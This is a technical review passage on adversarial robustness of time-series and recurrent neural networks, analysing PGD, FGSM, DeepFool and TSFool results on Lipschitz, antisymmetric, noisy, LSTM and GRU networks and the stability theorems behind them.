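| Attack and budget | Largest possible ℓ2 norm | Ordinary training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.87 | 47.93% | 49.28% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 1.00 | 25.37% | 70.11% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 2.00 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
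| ℓ2, 3.5 | 3.50 | 14.26% | 65.52% |

Every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 also fits within an ℓ2 budget of 2. Those perturbations left the reward-trained network with 15.76% accuracy, so its true robust accuracy at that ℓ2 budget can't be higher, although ℓ2 PGD measured 69.05%. At a budget of 3.5, the overestimate exceeds 61 points. The ℓ2 attack failed to find perturbations that existed within its budget. Perturbations that Zou and colleagues computed on the ordinary network with an ℓ2 budget of 7 confirm this, since they reduced the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%.

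Zou and colleagues attribute the gap to the reward-trained network's gradients, which are smaller and keep changing direction during an attack. The sign step of ℓ∞ PGD ignores gradient size, so the defence loses its effect. But the normalised ℓ2 step also ignores gradient size, so small gradients alone can't explain the gap. An ℓ2 step mostly changes the few values with the largest gradients, while a sign step changes all values by the same amount. If the largest gradients are misleading, the sign step is probably affected less.

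The experiment did not include recurrent networks. Their gradients are often very uneven over time, so the same failure seems possible. Anyone who has attacked a network under both norms can check for it without running new attacks, by comparing the accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack with the accuracy under an ℓ2 attack whose budget is at least √n times the ℓ∞ budget. If accuracy is higher under the ℓ2 attack, that attack was too weak.

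### Do these norms measure what people notice?

Shuffling the entries of a perturbation in time leaves every ℓp norm unchanged, so a slow drift and a rapid zigzag can have the same size. People notice the zigzag much sooner on a plotted curve. Sign steps tend to produce zigzags because they move each value up or down by the full step, regardless of its neighbours. *SWAP* (2023) describes the result as a sawtooth with sharp peaks, which is easier to see in a time series than the same attack is in an image. Wang, Du and colleagues give the example of changing a single value by 37.72%, which is hard to find in a photograph but obvious in a heartbeat signal.

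One remedy is to make the perturbation smoother by penalising differences between the changes at neighbouring time steps. This weakens attacks on some networks more than on others. In the three-step model with w = 0.5, the strongest ℓ∞ attack lowers every input by ε, so it incurs no penalty. With w = −0.5, the strongest attack lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second, and an attacker who must change all three by the same amount loses more than half of the effect. A smoothness rule can therefore change which of two networks looks more robust.

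*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* proposes changing only the short segments that best distinguish the classes. In its tests, choosing these segments instead of random ones of the same length reduced the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation.

TSFool, the attack by Wang, Du and colleagues, uses a different criterion. It asks whether the altered series still fits in with its own class. Let m_i be the average of all series in the true class i, d_i their average distance from m_i, and m_j and d_j the same for the class j that the network wrongly chooses. The "camouflage coefficient" of an altered series x′ is

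C = (‖x′ − m_i‖ / d_i) / (‖x′ − m_j‖ / d_j)

A coefficient below 1 means that x′ is still closer to its own class than to the class the network assigns it, relative to how widely each class spreads. To keep the coefficient low, TSFool looks for a series that the network misclassifies even though it resembles its own class. It then moves the most similar correctly classified series towards the misclassified one until the prediction is about to change, and adds a little noise to cross the decision boundary. The average coefficient was 0.81 for TSFool, 0.99 for PGD and 1.08 for FGSM. In a separate test, 65 volunteers compared seven pairs of heartbeats altered by TSFool and PGD, and chose TSFool's version as the better fit to the original class in 396 of 455 votes.

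PGD's changes to those heartbeats were also about twice as large (9.22% of the data's range, compared with 4.41%), so size alone could explain much of the preference. Results for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation, support this explanation. Its changes were almost as small as TSFool's on average, and four anomaly detectors detected both attacks at similarly low rates, though it fooled the LSTMs less often. The coefficient also relies on value-by-value distances and class averages, which can both mislead when similar heartbeats start at different moments.

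Dynamic time warping handles such shifts by stretching and compressing the time axis to best align two curves. By this measure, TSFool's heartbeats were again closer to the originals, with an average distance of 0.64 compared with 1.17 for PGD's. But because the measure discounts shifts in time, it is unsuitable where timing is informative, as it is in an irregular heartbeat.

Often no person looks at the signal, so it is better to base perturbation limits on what the sensor and its surroundings could produce. Fink and colleagues took their limits from noise recorded in normal operation, and included a shared disturbance because both detectors respond to the same beam. Their network also takes overlapping windows as input, so a change to one reading has to be the same in every window that contains it. Even so, a single perturbation changed the network's output across a run of neighbouring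 windows in the one recording they attacked this way. These limits require measurements from the specific device, which makes them hard to use for comparing architectures across data sets.

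## Recurrent networks designed for stability under PGD, DeepFool and FGSM

Erichson and colleagues ran PGD and DeepFool on three continuous-time recurrent networks trained on MNIST digits. Their design, the Lipschitz RNN, kept the highest accuracy under every attack. They used stability theory to design it so that a small disturbance to the hidden state would not grow over a long sequence. The theory may explain the result, but only to the extent that it still applies after training.

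### Three networks from one equation

The hidden state of a Lipschitz RNN follows

dh/dt = Ah + tanh(Wh + Ux + b)

and a matrix D turns the final state into scores. The linear term Ah acts on the state directly, while the tanh term brings in the input x. The name refers to tanh, whose output never changes by more than its input does.

Removing the linear term gives the neural ODE RNN:

dh/dt = tanh(Wh + Ux + b)

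The antisymmetric RNN has no linear term either, and it also restricts the weights that act on the state:

dh/dt = tanh((M − Mᵀ − γI)h + Ux + b)

Mᵀ is the transpose of M, with rows and columns exchanged. The matrix S = M − Mᵀ is antisymmetric, so transposing it reverses its sign. In the linear equation dh/dt = Sh, S rotates the state without changing its length, so a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks. The small number γ adds slight damping. *Discovering long term dependencies in noisy time series data using deep learning* (2020) describes a gated version, which also multiplies each unit's update by a number between 0 and 1.

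*Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the state of two tanh units without input still travels around a closed loop. A disturbance moves the state to a neighbouring loop, where it stays. But larger loops take longer to complete, so two states that start close together can drift apart along their loops.

An antisymmetric matrix has fewer than half as many free entries as a full one, and by itself it can describe only oscillation, not growth or decay. Erichson and colleagues therefore build both A and W from a mixture:

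(1 − β)(M + Mᵀ) + β(M − Mᵀ) − γI

A and W each have their own M. Setting β = 1 leaves only the antisymmetric part and the damping, while β = 0.5 gives an unrestricted matrix. Values of β between 0.65 and 0.85 worked best in the reported tests.

### What the stability theorem requires

An equilibrium is a state at which dh/dt is zero for a given input. The published version of the Lipschitz RNN paper (2021) has a theorem with two alternative conditions, each of which guarantees that the state approaches the equilibrium exponentially fast from any starting point. For tanh, condition (a) is

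A_sym = (A + Aᵀ)/2 is negative definite, and σ_min(A_sym) > σ_max(W)

If A_sym is negative definite, all its eigenvalues are below zero and the linear term damps every state. The smallest singular value of A_sym, σ_min(A_sym), is then the slowest rate of damping, and the largest singular value of W, σ_max(W), is the most W can stretch a state. The damping must therefore exceed the strongest possible feedback through the tanh.

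The first version of the paper, from 2020, required only that the eigenvalues of A have negative real parts. That is not enough, as a single unit with A = −0.5 and W = 1 shows:

dh/dt = −0.5h + tanh(h)

This unit has an equilibrium at zero. Near zero, tanh(h) is almost equal to h, so the state initially moves away at a rate of about 0.5h, then settles near 1.9 or −1.9. If the network's answer is the sign of the state, a tiny perturbation at the start can determine the answer. Condition (a) excludes this unit because σ_max(W) = 1 is larger than 0.5.

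Unlike condition (a), condition (b) depends on the sign of the feedback. It requires, among other things, that AᵀW + WᵀA be positive definite. For a single unit with negative A, W must therefore be negative too, so the feedback also pulls the state back.

### From a perturbed input to a shifted state

The theorem applies when the state is disturbed but the inputs that follow are unchanged. An attacker changes the inputs, possibly at every step, but condition (a) also limits the effect of those changes.

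Let h be the state on the original sequence and h′ the state on the perturbed one, and suppose that at every moment the perturbation δ has an ℓ2 norm of at most s. The difference e = h′ − h starts at zero and follows

de/dt = Ae + tanh(Wh′ + U(x + δ) + b) − tanh(Wh + Ux + b)

The linear term shrinks the length of e at a rate of at least σ_min(A_sym). Since tanh never amplifies a difference, the other two terms together have a norm of at most σ_max(W)‖e‖ + ‖U‖s. With c = σ_min(A_sym) − σ_max(W), this gives

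d‖e‖/dt ≤ −c‖e‖ + ‖U‖s

and, if c > 0,

‖e(t)‖ ≤ (‖U‖s / c)(1 − exp(−ct)) ≤ ‖U‖s / c

The final bound does not depend on sequence length, unlike the exponentially growing bound of Deka and colleagues. If each step brings in one pixel, s equals the ℓ∞ budget ε. With eight pixels per step, s can be as large as √8 · ε ≈ 2.8ε.

A single unit with A = −1, W = 0.5 and U = 1 has c = 0.5, so a perturbation of 0.1 at every moment can shift its state by at most 0.2. The shift comes close to that limit if the unit stays where the slope of tanh is near 1. With W = −0.5, the bound is still 0.2, but the shift in that same region is only about 0.07 because the feedback opposes it.

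Let d_y and d_k be the rows of D that produce the scores for the true class y and another class k. A perturbation of size s can reduce the gap between those scores by at most ‖d_y − d_k‖ · ‖U‖s / c. If the gap exceeds this bound for every other class k, no perturbation of size s changes the network's answer.

Control engineers call this kind of bound incremental input-to-state stability, and *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) recommends it for assessing robustness to adversarial inputs. Bounds computed from the weights are usually conservative. The paper suggests estimating tighter ones from many simulated sequences, though an attacker might find a worse sequence than any of those simulated. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) instead uses optimisation to certify RNNs against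 bounded perturbations.

#### The price in memory

The damping that limits a perturbation also erases the effect of earlier inputs. Under condition (a), the effect of a change at the start shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ct). The recommended step size for pixel-by-pixel MNIST is 0.03, so 784 pixels take 23.5 units of time. To retain at least 10% of the first pixel's effect, the network needs c ≤ 0.098. The largest possible shift is then at least 9.2‖U‖s, compared with 23.5‖U‖s when damping and feedback exactly cancel (c = 0), so the guarantee improves by a factor of at most 2.6.

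A network can avoid part of this tradeoff by damping some directions of the state and preserving others. In another test, Erichson and colleagues fed their Lipschitz RNN the 32 rows of a small colour photograph, followed by 968 steps of random noise. It classified 59.0% of the photographs correctly, compared with 48.3% for the antisymmetric RNN and 11.6% for an LSTM, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing. The Lipschitz RNN can evidently hold information through the noise, but an attacker can aim at the directions it preserves.

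### How much of the guarantee survives training

Erichson and colleagues say that their construction makes instability during training less likely but cannot guarantee stability. They prove that one gradient step of size η changes the eigenvalues of the symmetric parts of A and W by an amount of order η(1 − β)², so a β close to 1 keeps those eigenvalues near their starting values. In their MNIST plots, the weights stay in the region of condition (b) for more of training when β is larger.

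Condition (a) probably doesn't hold even at the start. With the recommended β = 0.75 and γ = 0.001,

A_sym = 0.25(M + Mᵀ) − 0.001 I

M begins as a random matrix, so M + Mᵀ has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. A shift of 0.001 is too small to make them all negative. For 128 units, random matrix theory predicts that the largest eigenvalue of A_sym is about 0.005 if the listed spread of the starting weights is a standard deviation, and about 0.22 if it is a variance. Training could bring A_sym into the required range, but the method does not ensure this.

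Training does seem to favour a weaker kind of stability. In the first version of the paper, networks whose A had eigenvalues with positive real parts learned nothing useful. But negative real parts only rule out growth in the linear term in the long run. The matrix

A = [−0.1, 2; 0, −0.1]

has −0.1 as its only eigenvalue, yet in dh/dt = Ah a disturbance to the second unit produces one about seven times as large in the first unit before both fade. The peak comes after 10 units of time, well within the 23.5 of a digit. An attacker needs the disturbance to be large only when the network gives its answer.

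The theorem also describes the differential equation, but the network itself uses Euler steps. With A = −1, a step of 0.03 multiplies the state by 0.97, but a step of 3 would multiply it by −2. Erichson and colleagues chose β and γ with this limit in mind.

The theorem explains why the design should help, but it doesn't guarantee a robustness margin for the tested networks, so the evidence that they are robust comes from the attack results.

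### PGD and DeepFool on 98-step digits

Erichson and colleagues attacked the networks in the 98-step format, with 7 iterations per attack and a step size of 0.01 for PGD. The table gives the accuracy under attack, with the error rate in brackets.

| Network | PGD | DeepFool, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE RNN | 88.5% (11.5%) | 69.6% (30.4%) | 44.5% (55.5%) |
| Antisymmetric RNN | 84.7% (15.3%) | 83.4% (16.6%) | 44.3% (55.7%) |
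| Lipschitz RNN | 93.0% (7.0%) | 89.2% (10.8%) | 54.1% (45.9%) |

The Lipschitz RNN performs best in all three columns, and under PGD it makes fewer than half as many errors as the antisymmetric RNN. The antisymmetric RNN is last by 3.8 points under PGD, but the neural ODE RNN is last by 13.8 points under ℓ2 DeepFool. Under ℓ∞ DeepFool, these two networks are nearly equal.

The norm may explain this reversal better than the algorithm does. The paper doesn't say which norm the PGD column uses, but it was probably ℓ∞. Seven normalised ℓ2 steps of 0.01 could change a digit by at most 0.07 in ℓ2 norm, the same as altering one pixel by 0.07, which seems far too little to cause error rates of 7% to 15%. If PGD did use ℓ∞, the antisymmetric RNN comes last under both ℓ∞ attacks, though by only 0.2 points under DeepFool, and the neural ODE RNN comes last under ℓ2. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the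 perturbation on the most sensitive pixels, so a network with very uneven gradients would do worse under ℓ2. Measuring the two networks' gradients would test this explanation.

#### What the missing settings could change

The paper does not report the budget ε, the accuracy on unaltered digits in the 98-step format, the spread over training runs or the cap on DeepFool. The appendix lists learning rates, step sizes and starting weights for the other experiments, but not these values. The code is public and may contain them.

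Differences in clean accuracy are unlikely to change the ranking. On 784-step digits, the antisymmetric RNN reached 98.0% and the best run of the Lipschitz RNN reached 99.4%. If those figures also applied here, PGD would succeed on 13.6% of the digits that the antisymmetric RNN originally classified correctly and 6.4% of those that the Lipschitz RNN did, so the gap would barely shrink.

Chance in the choice of test digits is also an unlikely explanation. With 10,000 digits, the 4.5-point lead over the neural ODE RNN under PGD is about eleven standard errors. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Across ten runs of the Lipschitz RNN, accuracy on unaltered 784-step digits differed by at most 0.4 points, but it may vary more under attack. The table also appears to describe only one network of each design.

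The Lipschitz RNN may also be larger, which could explain part of its lead. With 128 units and both A and W to train, it has about 34,000 parameters on the 784-step task, compared with 10,000 for the antisymmetric RNN.

The strength of PGD matters most. Starting from the original digit, seven sign steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.07, which is less than the budget if ε was 0.1 or more. If the attack worked on normalised pixels, 0.07 would be only about 0.02 on the original scale. A random start could have moved pixels further. The measured accuracies are upper limits on robust accuracy, and a longer attack could lower them by different amounts for each network.

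DeepFool must have stopped early on the 44% to 89% of digits that the networks still classified correctly. The paper defines its attacks by a limit on the norm, which suggests that a cap on the perturbation stopped the attack. If the cap was the same number in both norms, that would also explain why accuracy is so much higher under ℓ2, since the ℓ2 ball is much smaller than the ℓ∞ ball with the same radius. The DeepFool columns would then reflect estimated margins. If the limit of seven iterations stopped the attack instead, they would partly reflect how curved each network is.

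### Curvature in the weights

Erichson and colleagues offer further evidence from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights A, W and U. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change.

| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE RNN | 0.30 | 4.7 | 37.6 |
| Antisymmetric RNN | 0.24 | 4.8 | 35.5 |
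| Lipschitz RNN | 0.14 | 3.1 | 23.2 |

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. All three figures are lowest for the Lipschitz RNN, so small errors in its weights should raise the loss less, which would help when storing the weights at low precision, for example.

An adversarial perturbation changes the input but not the weights. For a linear score w·x, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to ‖x‖², while its curvature with respect to the input is proportional to ‖w‖². Either curvature can therefore be low when the other is high.

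In a recurrent network, changing the input weights U by ΔU has the same effect at step t as perturbing the input by a δ_t that satisfies Uδ_t = ΔU x_t. But the same ΔU applies at all 98 steps and has no effect where the pixels are black, whereas an attacker can choose a separate δ_t for every step, including the black ones. The Hessian figures are therefore only weak evidence about robustness to PGD or DeepFool.

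### Training with noise in the hidden state

Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, kept the equation of the Lipschitz RNN but added random noise to its state during training. Three of the four researchers, including Erichson, had also worked on the Lipschitz RNN, so this is a follow-up by largely the same group and not an independent replication. Each training step is

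h_{m+1} = h_m + Δt · f(h_m, x_m) + √Δt · σ(h_m, x_m) · ξ_m

where f is the right-hand side of the differential equation, ξ_m is a vector of random numbers and σ sets the size of the noise. Part of the noise has a constant size (additive) and part grows with the rate of change f (multiplicative). Both are switched off once training ends, so an attacker faces an ordinary deterministic network. Its gradients are exact, and random outputs can't be the reason an attack fails.

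Adding noise to the state during training should help against perturbed inputs because the noise and the perturbations affect the output through the same products of state-to-state Jacobians. Lim and colleagues prove that, for weak noise and small time steps, adding the noise is on average about the same as adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty grows with the squares of those Jacobian products, so training favours weights that pass on less of each disturbance. The penalty also depends on how sharply the loss curves at the final state. For digits that the network already classifies with near certainty, the cross-entropy loss is almost flat, so the penalty nearly vanishes.

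#### A lower bound on the margin

Lim and colleagues connect these Jacobian products to the ℓ2 margin of a correctly classified training sequence:

margin ≥ o / (C · Σ Δt ‖Φ_m‖)

The bound again divides a score gap by a Lipschitz constant, here obtained from the chain rule. The score o is √2 times the difference between the probabilities of the true class and the most probable other class. C is the norm of the output matrix times the largest immediate effect of an input on the rate of change of the state. Φ_m is the product of the Jacobians from just after step m to the end, and the theorem uses its largest norm over the range of possible inputs.

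As a rough example, suppose the network is almost certain (o ≈ √2), every ‖Φ_m‖ is 1 and C is 1. With 784 steps of 0.01, the sum is 7.84, so the guaranteed margin is 0.18. An FGSM perturbation of 0.1 per pixel has an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.8, about 15 times as large. A perturbation of norm 0.18 spread evenly over the pixels would change each one by only 0.006.

The bound is looser than necessary. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square root of the sum of (Δt ‖Φ_m‖)² can replace the sum of Δt ‖Φ_m‖. When all steps have equal influence, this makes the guaranteed margin √784 = 28 times as large. The bound also depends on the scale of the output matrix. If the network is nearly certain, doubling that matrix barely changes o but doubles C, so the bound halves although every prediction and every margin stays the same.

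Smaller Jacobian products raise the bound at the cost of memory, so Lim and colleagues recommend designs that keep these norms close to 1.

#### Does the noise itself stabilise the network?

Another of their theorems bounds the rate Λ at which two nearby states separate in the long run. Suppose that the difference between the noise terms at two states is always exactly σ₀ times the distance between the states. For tanh, the bound is then

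Λ ≤ λ_max(A_sym) + σ_max(W) − σ₀²/2

Without noise, requiring the right-hand side to be negative gives condition (a) again. With noise, the last term can make an otherwise unstable network stable. Purely additive noise is the same for both states, so it cancels out of their difference and contributes nothing to this term.

This effect can't account for the robustness of the finished networks, because the noise is removed before the attack. The effect was also very small during training. The MNIST experiments used a multiplicative noise level of 0.02, which gives σ₀²/2 ≈ 0.0002 if f changes about as fast as the state. The weights learned under noise are a much more plausible explanation.

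### FGSM on 784-step digits

Lim and colleagues attacked their networks with FGSM on the full sequence of 784 single pixels. Besides the Lipschitz and antisymmetric RNNs, they included two other designs intended to preserve information over long sequences.

The exponential RNN works in discrete steps and uses an orthogonal matrix, computed as the matrix exponential of an antisymmetric matrix. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so only the nonlinear function can change the size of a disturbance.

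The coupled oscillatory RNN (coRNN) treats its units as a network of springs that the input pushes:

d²h/dt² = tanh(Wh + Z dh/dt + Ux + b) − γh − κ dh/dt

The term −γh pulls each unit back towards zero, and −κ dh/dt is friction. W and Z link the units to each other.

Every network had 128 units, and each figure below is the average accuracy over ten training runs. The budget r is the change per pixel. The numbers after "Noisy RNN" are the levels of multiplicative and additive noise.

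| Network | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric RNN | 97.5% | 79.4% | 24.7% | 11.4% | 10.2% |
| Exponential RNN | 96.7% | 94.5% | 59.3% | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| coRNN | 99.1% | 97.5% | 85.5% | 55.9% | 35.1% |
| Lipschitz RNN | 99.2% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 58.9% | 37.1% |
| Noisy RNN (0.02 / 0.02) | 99.1% | 98.8% | 94.3% | 79.6% | 58.3% |
| Noisy RNN (0.02 / 0.05) | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 86.8% | 70.6% |

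At r = 0.1, FGSM succeeds on 88% of the digits that the antisymmetric RNN had classified correctly. The success rate is 80% for the exponential RNN, 44% for the coRNN, 41% for the Lipschitz RNN, and 20% and 12% for the noisy networks. The networks' accuracies on unaltered digits are within 2.5 points of each other, so clean accuracy gives almost no indication of these differences.

The coRNN and the Lipschitz RNN have similar accuracy at every perturbation budget, although their equations are very different. The antisymmetric RNN, whose equations are much closer to the Lipschitz RNN's, loses 18 points of accuracy when pixels are perturbed by 0.01.

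#### Why did the antisymmetric network do so badly?

Its weakness isn't specific to adversarial perturbations. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced its accuracy to 45.7%, while the Lipschitz RNN kept 98.4%. Then Lim and colleagues shuffled the pixels of all digits in the same fixed order and trained the networks again:

| Network | Pixels in order, no noise | In order, noise 0.1 | Shuffled, no noise | Shuffled, noise 0.1 |
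|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric RNN | 97.5% | 45.7% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| coRNN | 99.1% | 96.6% | 96.1% | 65.1% |
| Lipschitz RNN | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.9% | 95.4% |

On shuffled pixels, the noise lowers the antisymmetric RNN's accuracy by less than half a point, and the network does far better than the coRNN. When random black and white pixels replace 10% of the shuffled image, it also slightly outperforms the Lipschitz RNN, 72.6% to 70.8%. Its equation is the same on both tasks, so the architecture alone can't explain the collapse on ordered pixels. One possible cause is that ordered digits end in a long run of black pixels. Noise or an attack can change these pixels to values they almost never have in training, shortly before the network classifies the image.

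Poor tuning is another possibility. Lim and colleagues knew of no official public code for the antisymmetric RNN, so they wrote their own version, with γ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01. *Constructing Gradient Controllable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2019) reports that learning depends so heavily on these two settings that finding good values takes a dense grid search.

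The Euler method can also amplify disturbances, because it slightly lengthens a rotating state at each step, by a factor of √(1 + (Δt·ω)²) for a rotation at ω radians per unit of time. In the steep range of tanh, with ω = 5 and Δt = 0.01, a disturbance would grow 2.7-fold over 784 steps. Preventing this would take a γ of about 0.125, far more than 0.001. It is unknown whether the trained networks contain rotations that fast, but anyone with the weights could check.

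Under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, the antisymmetric RNN classified 96.6% of ECG recordings correctly, compared with 97.4% for the Lipschitz RNN and 97.5% for the noisy RNN. With three times as much noise, accuracy fell to 77.0%, 88.9% and 92.6%, respectively. The ECG comparison did not include FGSM or any other adversarial attack.

#### How much of the gain comes from noise?

At r = 0.1, the better noisy network leads the Lipschitz RNN by 28 points, but the two also differed in learning rate and time step. Lim and colleagues trained the noisy networks with a learning rate of 0.001 and a time step of 0.01. For the Lipschitz RNN, they say they followed the recommended values, which are 0.003 and 0.03. Under their margin bound, a time step one third as long triples the guaranteed margin if the Jacobian norms and C stay the same, even without noise. Training a Lipschitz RNN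 with the smaller time step would show how much the step size matters.

The two noisy networks allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the additive noise. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 increased accuracy by 7 points at r = 0.1 and by 12 points at r = 0.15, without lowering clean accuracy. This is good evidence that noise in training helps against FGSM. However, too much noise lowers clean accuracy, and on shuffled digits the noisy networks were already about one point less accurate than the Lipschitz RNN before any perturbation.

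### The limits of one gradient step

At r = 0.15, FGSM's single step can go well past the region where the gradient is reliable. The antisymmetric RNN's accuracy levels off at about 10%, as that of Deka and colleagues' plain RNN did under their one-pass attack, and a stronger attack should bring it closer to zero. The accuracies of 37.1% for the Lipschitz RNN and 70.6% for the noisy network are likewise only upper bounds on their robust accuracy at this budget.

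It is hard to predict how far PGD would lower these accuracies. Noisy training appears to make the loss smoother, and on a smooth loss a single-step attack should come closer to matching a multi-step one. Lim's group shows that the noisy network has a flatter loss surface, but with respect to the weights, not the inputs. If the noisy networks' loss is instead more curved along the attack direction, PGD could remove much of their lead.

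The two studies' results are too inconsistent to fill the gap. Interpolation in the FGSM table suggests that the Lipschitz RNN would reach the 93.0% that Erichson and colleagues measured under PGD at a budget of about 0.026, and the antisymmetric RNN would reach its 84.7% at about 0.007. No single budget reproduces both results, and PGD should need a smaller budget than FGSM to do the same damage. The sequence format may account for part of the discrepancy, since a perturbation passes through at most 97 later updates in one study and 783 in the other. Differences in training could account for the rest. The Lipschitz RNN outperforms the antisymmetric RNN in both studies, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the setup.

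No later study seems to have attacked the Lipschitz, antisymmetric or noisy units with a long PGD run, several restarts and a stated budget. *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers* (2024) also found that noise helps, in a different family of networks, but it used random attacks rather than gradient-based ones. A result on text in *RNN-Guard* (2023) suggests that a stronger attack could lower accuracy considerably. An adversarially trained RNN kept 67.00% accuracy under PGD but only 29.54% under an adaptive attack, which is tailored to the defence being tested.

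## LSTM, GRU and liquid networks under attack

The Lipschitz and antisymmetric RNNs grew out of stability theory. LSTMs and GRUs are far more common in practice, but their equations don't guarantee that a disturbance will fade. Their gates let each new input change how much of the past the network keeps, so an attacker who controls the input also has some control over the memory.

### What a gate does to a perturbation

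An LSTM's forget gate sets how much of a memory cell's old content to keep at each step, and its input gate sets how much new content to add. Both gates are sigmoid functions σ of the current input and the previous hidden state.

An input gate near zero keeps the current input out of memory, so gating could reduce the effect of perturbations that make an input unusual, if training taught the network to close the gate on such inputs. But the gate depends on the same input that the attacker is changing, so a white-box attacker can use the gradient to find which way to change each input value to open the gate.

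A closed gate can also hide a weakness from gradient attacks. Suppose the sum inside the sigmoid is −4.6, so the gate is at 0.01. Judging by the slope there, raising the sum by 4.6 would open the gate by only another 0.05, but it would actually open to 0.5. PGD and DeepFool both start from that slope, so they could easily miss the weakness.

Gates could also make attacks more effective, since a cell that retains useful content for a long time retains a perturbation just as well. Lechner and Hasani (2020), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies in Irregularly-Sampled Time Series*, prove that gradients in continuous-time RNNs vanish or explode whichever solver computes the state. They therefore add an LSTM-style memory through which errors propagate at constant strength during training. The same derivatives describe how a change to the memory travels forwards, so an attacker's change would also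 keep its full strength.

Small changes can add up in such a cell. With the forget gate at 0.99 and the input gate fully open, a perturbation that adds 0.01 to the candidate at every step eventually shifts the cell by 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. In a GRU, the shares of old state and new candidate add up to 1, so a GRU with the same memory length has an update gate of 0.01, which keeps 99% of the old state and admits only 1% of the candidate. If the gate stays fixed, shifting every candidate by 0.01 shifts the state by at most 0.01. Robustness depends on the shift relative to the score gap, and the real signal also accumulates less in the GRU, so the smaller shift doesn't make it a hundred times as robust.

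An attacker can also erase an LSTM cell's memory by slightly lowering its forget gate at every step. With a pre-activation of 4.6, the gate's value is 0.99 and the cell keeps 37% of its content after 100 steps. Lowering the pre-activation to 3.6 at every step reduces the gate's value only to 0.973, but the cell then keeps less than 7%.

Gated networks should resist attacks better than a plain RNN of similar accuracy if the protective effect dominates, and worse if persistence and erasure dominate.

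### Plain RNNs compared with gated ones

Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack and Defense*, compared plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, along with convolutional and mixed networks, on one classification task and five forecasting tasks. They concluded that GRUs and plain RNNs seemed the most vulnerable.

The classification results contradict this for the plain RNN. The task was to tell from brain-wave readings whether a person's eyes were open or closed. The success rates below follow from the published accuracies, assuming that the attacks never turned a wrong answer into a right one. BIM is the basic iterative method, essentially PGD without the random start.

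| Network | Accuracy without attack | FGSM success | BIM success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82% | 28% | 12% | 24% |
| Stacked LSTM | 82% | 24% | 10% | 18% |
| GRU | 81% | 27% | 9% | 25% |
| Plain RNN | 75% | 13% | 3% | 12% |

Attacks on the plain RNN have the lowest success rate in every column, even when the three networks with convolutional layers are included. The RNN's lower starting accuracy doesn't explain this, because under FGSM it still classified 65% of the readings correctly, compared with 59% for the LSTM and the GRU. Gates offered no visible protection on this task, though all the data come from a single 117-second recording.

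The published ranking must therefore be based on the forecasting tests. In these tests, the networks read 23 past values of a series, such as hourly temperature or electricity consumption, and predicted the next one. Under FGSM, the GRU and the plain RNN had larger errors than the LSTM on three of the five tasks, the same error on temperature and smaller errors on wind speed. On humidity and hurricane intensity, a network combining convolutional and LSTM layers had larger errors than both the GRU and the plain RNN.

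Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) nevertheless cite this ranking in *ReLATE+* as evidence that recurrent models are highly susceptible to attack. Their software stores the results of seven attacks, including DeepFool and Auto-PGD, on 14 architectures. For a new data set, it tries the models that did best on the most similar earlier data set, so it doesn't depend on a fixed ranking of architectures.

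### Why FGSM beat PGD

Galib and Bashyal also found FGSM stronger than both iterative attacks. On the brain-wave task, it caused more errors than PGD on five of the seven networks and more than BIM on all seven. FGSM should rarely outperform iterative attacks when their budgets are equal.

But the budgets may not have been equal, because Galib and Bashyal tuned ε (between 0.1 and 0.3), the step size and the number of iterations separately for each attack and model. The size of the forecast errors gives a clue to the ε values they used. The next hourly reading is usually close to the last one, so a good forecaster should pass a uniform shift of its inputs almost unchanged into its output. An attack with budget ε then produces an error of about ε.

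For electricity consumption, the root-mean-square errors were 0.22 to 0.28 under FGSM and 0.08 to 0.10 under BIM, roughly as expected if FGSM had a budget near 0.3 and BIM had one near 0.1. For temperature, each of the seven networks had the same error under both attacks, 0.09 or 0.10 for six of them, as expected if the forecasters were nearly linear and both attacks had a budget of 0.1. These budgets are a guess without a list of the settings, but they would explain the pattern without FGSM being unusually strong.

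Galib and Bashyal suggest instead that BIM is weak because it starts from the original input. FGSM starts there too, so this can't be the reason. With a step size of at least 0.1 and a budget of 0.1, BIM's first step would equal the FGSM perturbation, and BIM could be weaker only if later steps weakened the attack.

If the budget varied between models, the ranking of architectures loses most of its value. On electricity consumption, the error under FGSM was 0.28 for the GRU and 0.26 for the LSTM, a gap that a slightly larger budget for the GRU could produce. The difference between the FGSM and BIM columns is about ten times as large as that gap.

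After adversarial training, the LSTM classified 81% of the FGSM inputs correctly, but only 65% of the PGD inputs. Galib and Bashyal computed those inputs on the original networks and did not attack the retrained ones. The figures therefore measure how well the old perturbations transfer to the retrained LSTM. A new attack on it would probably cause more errors.

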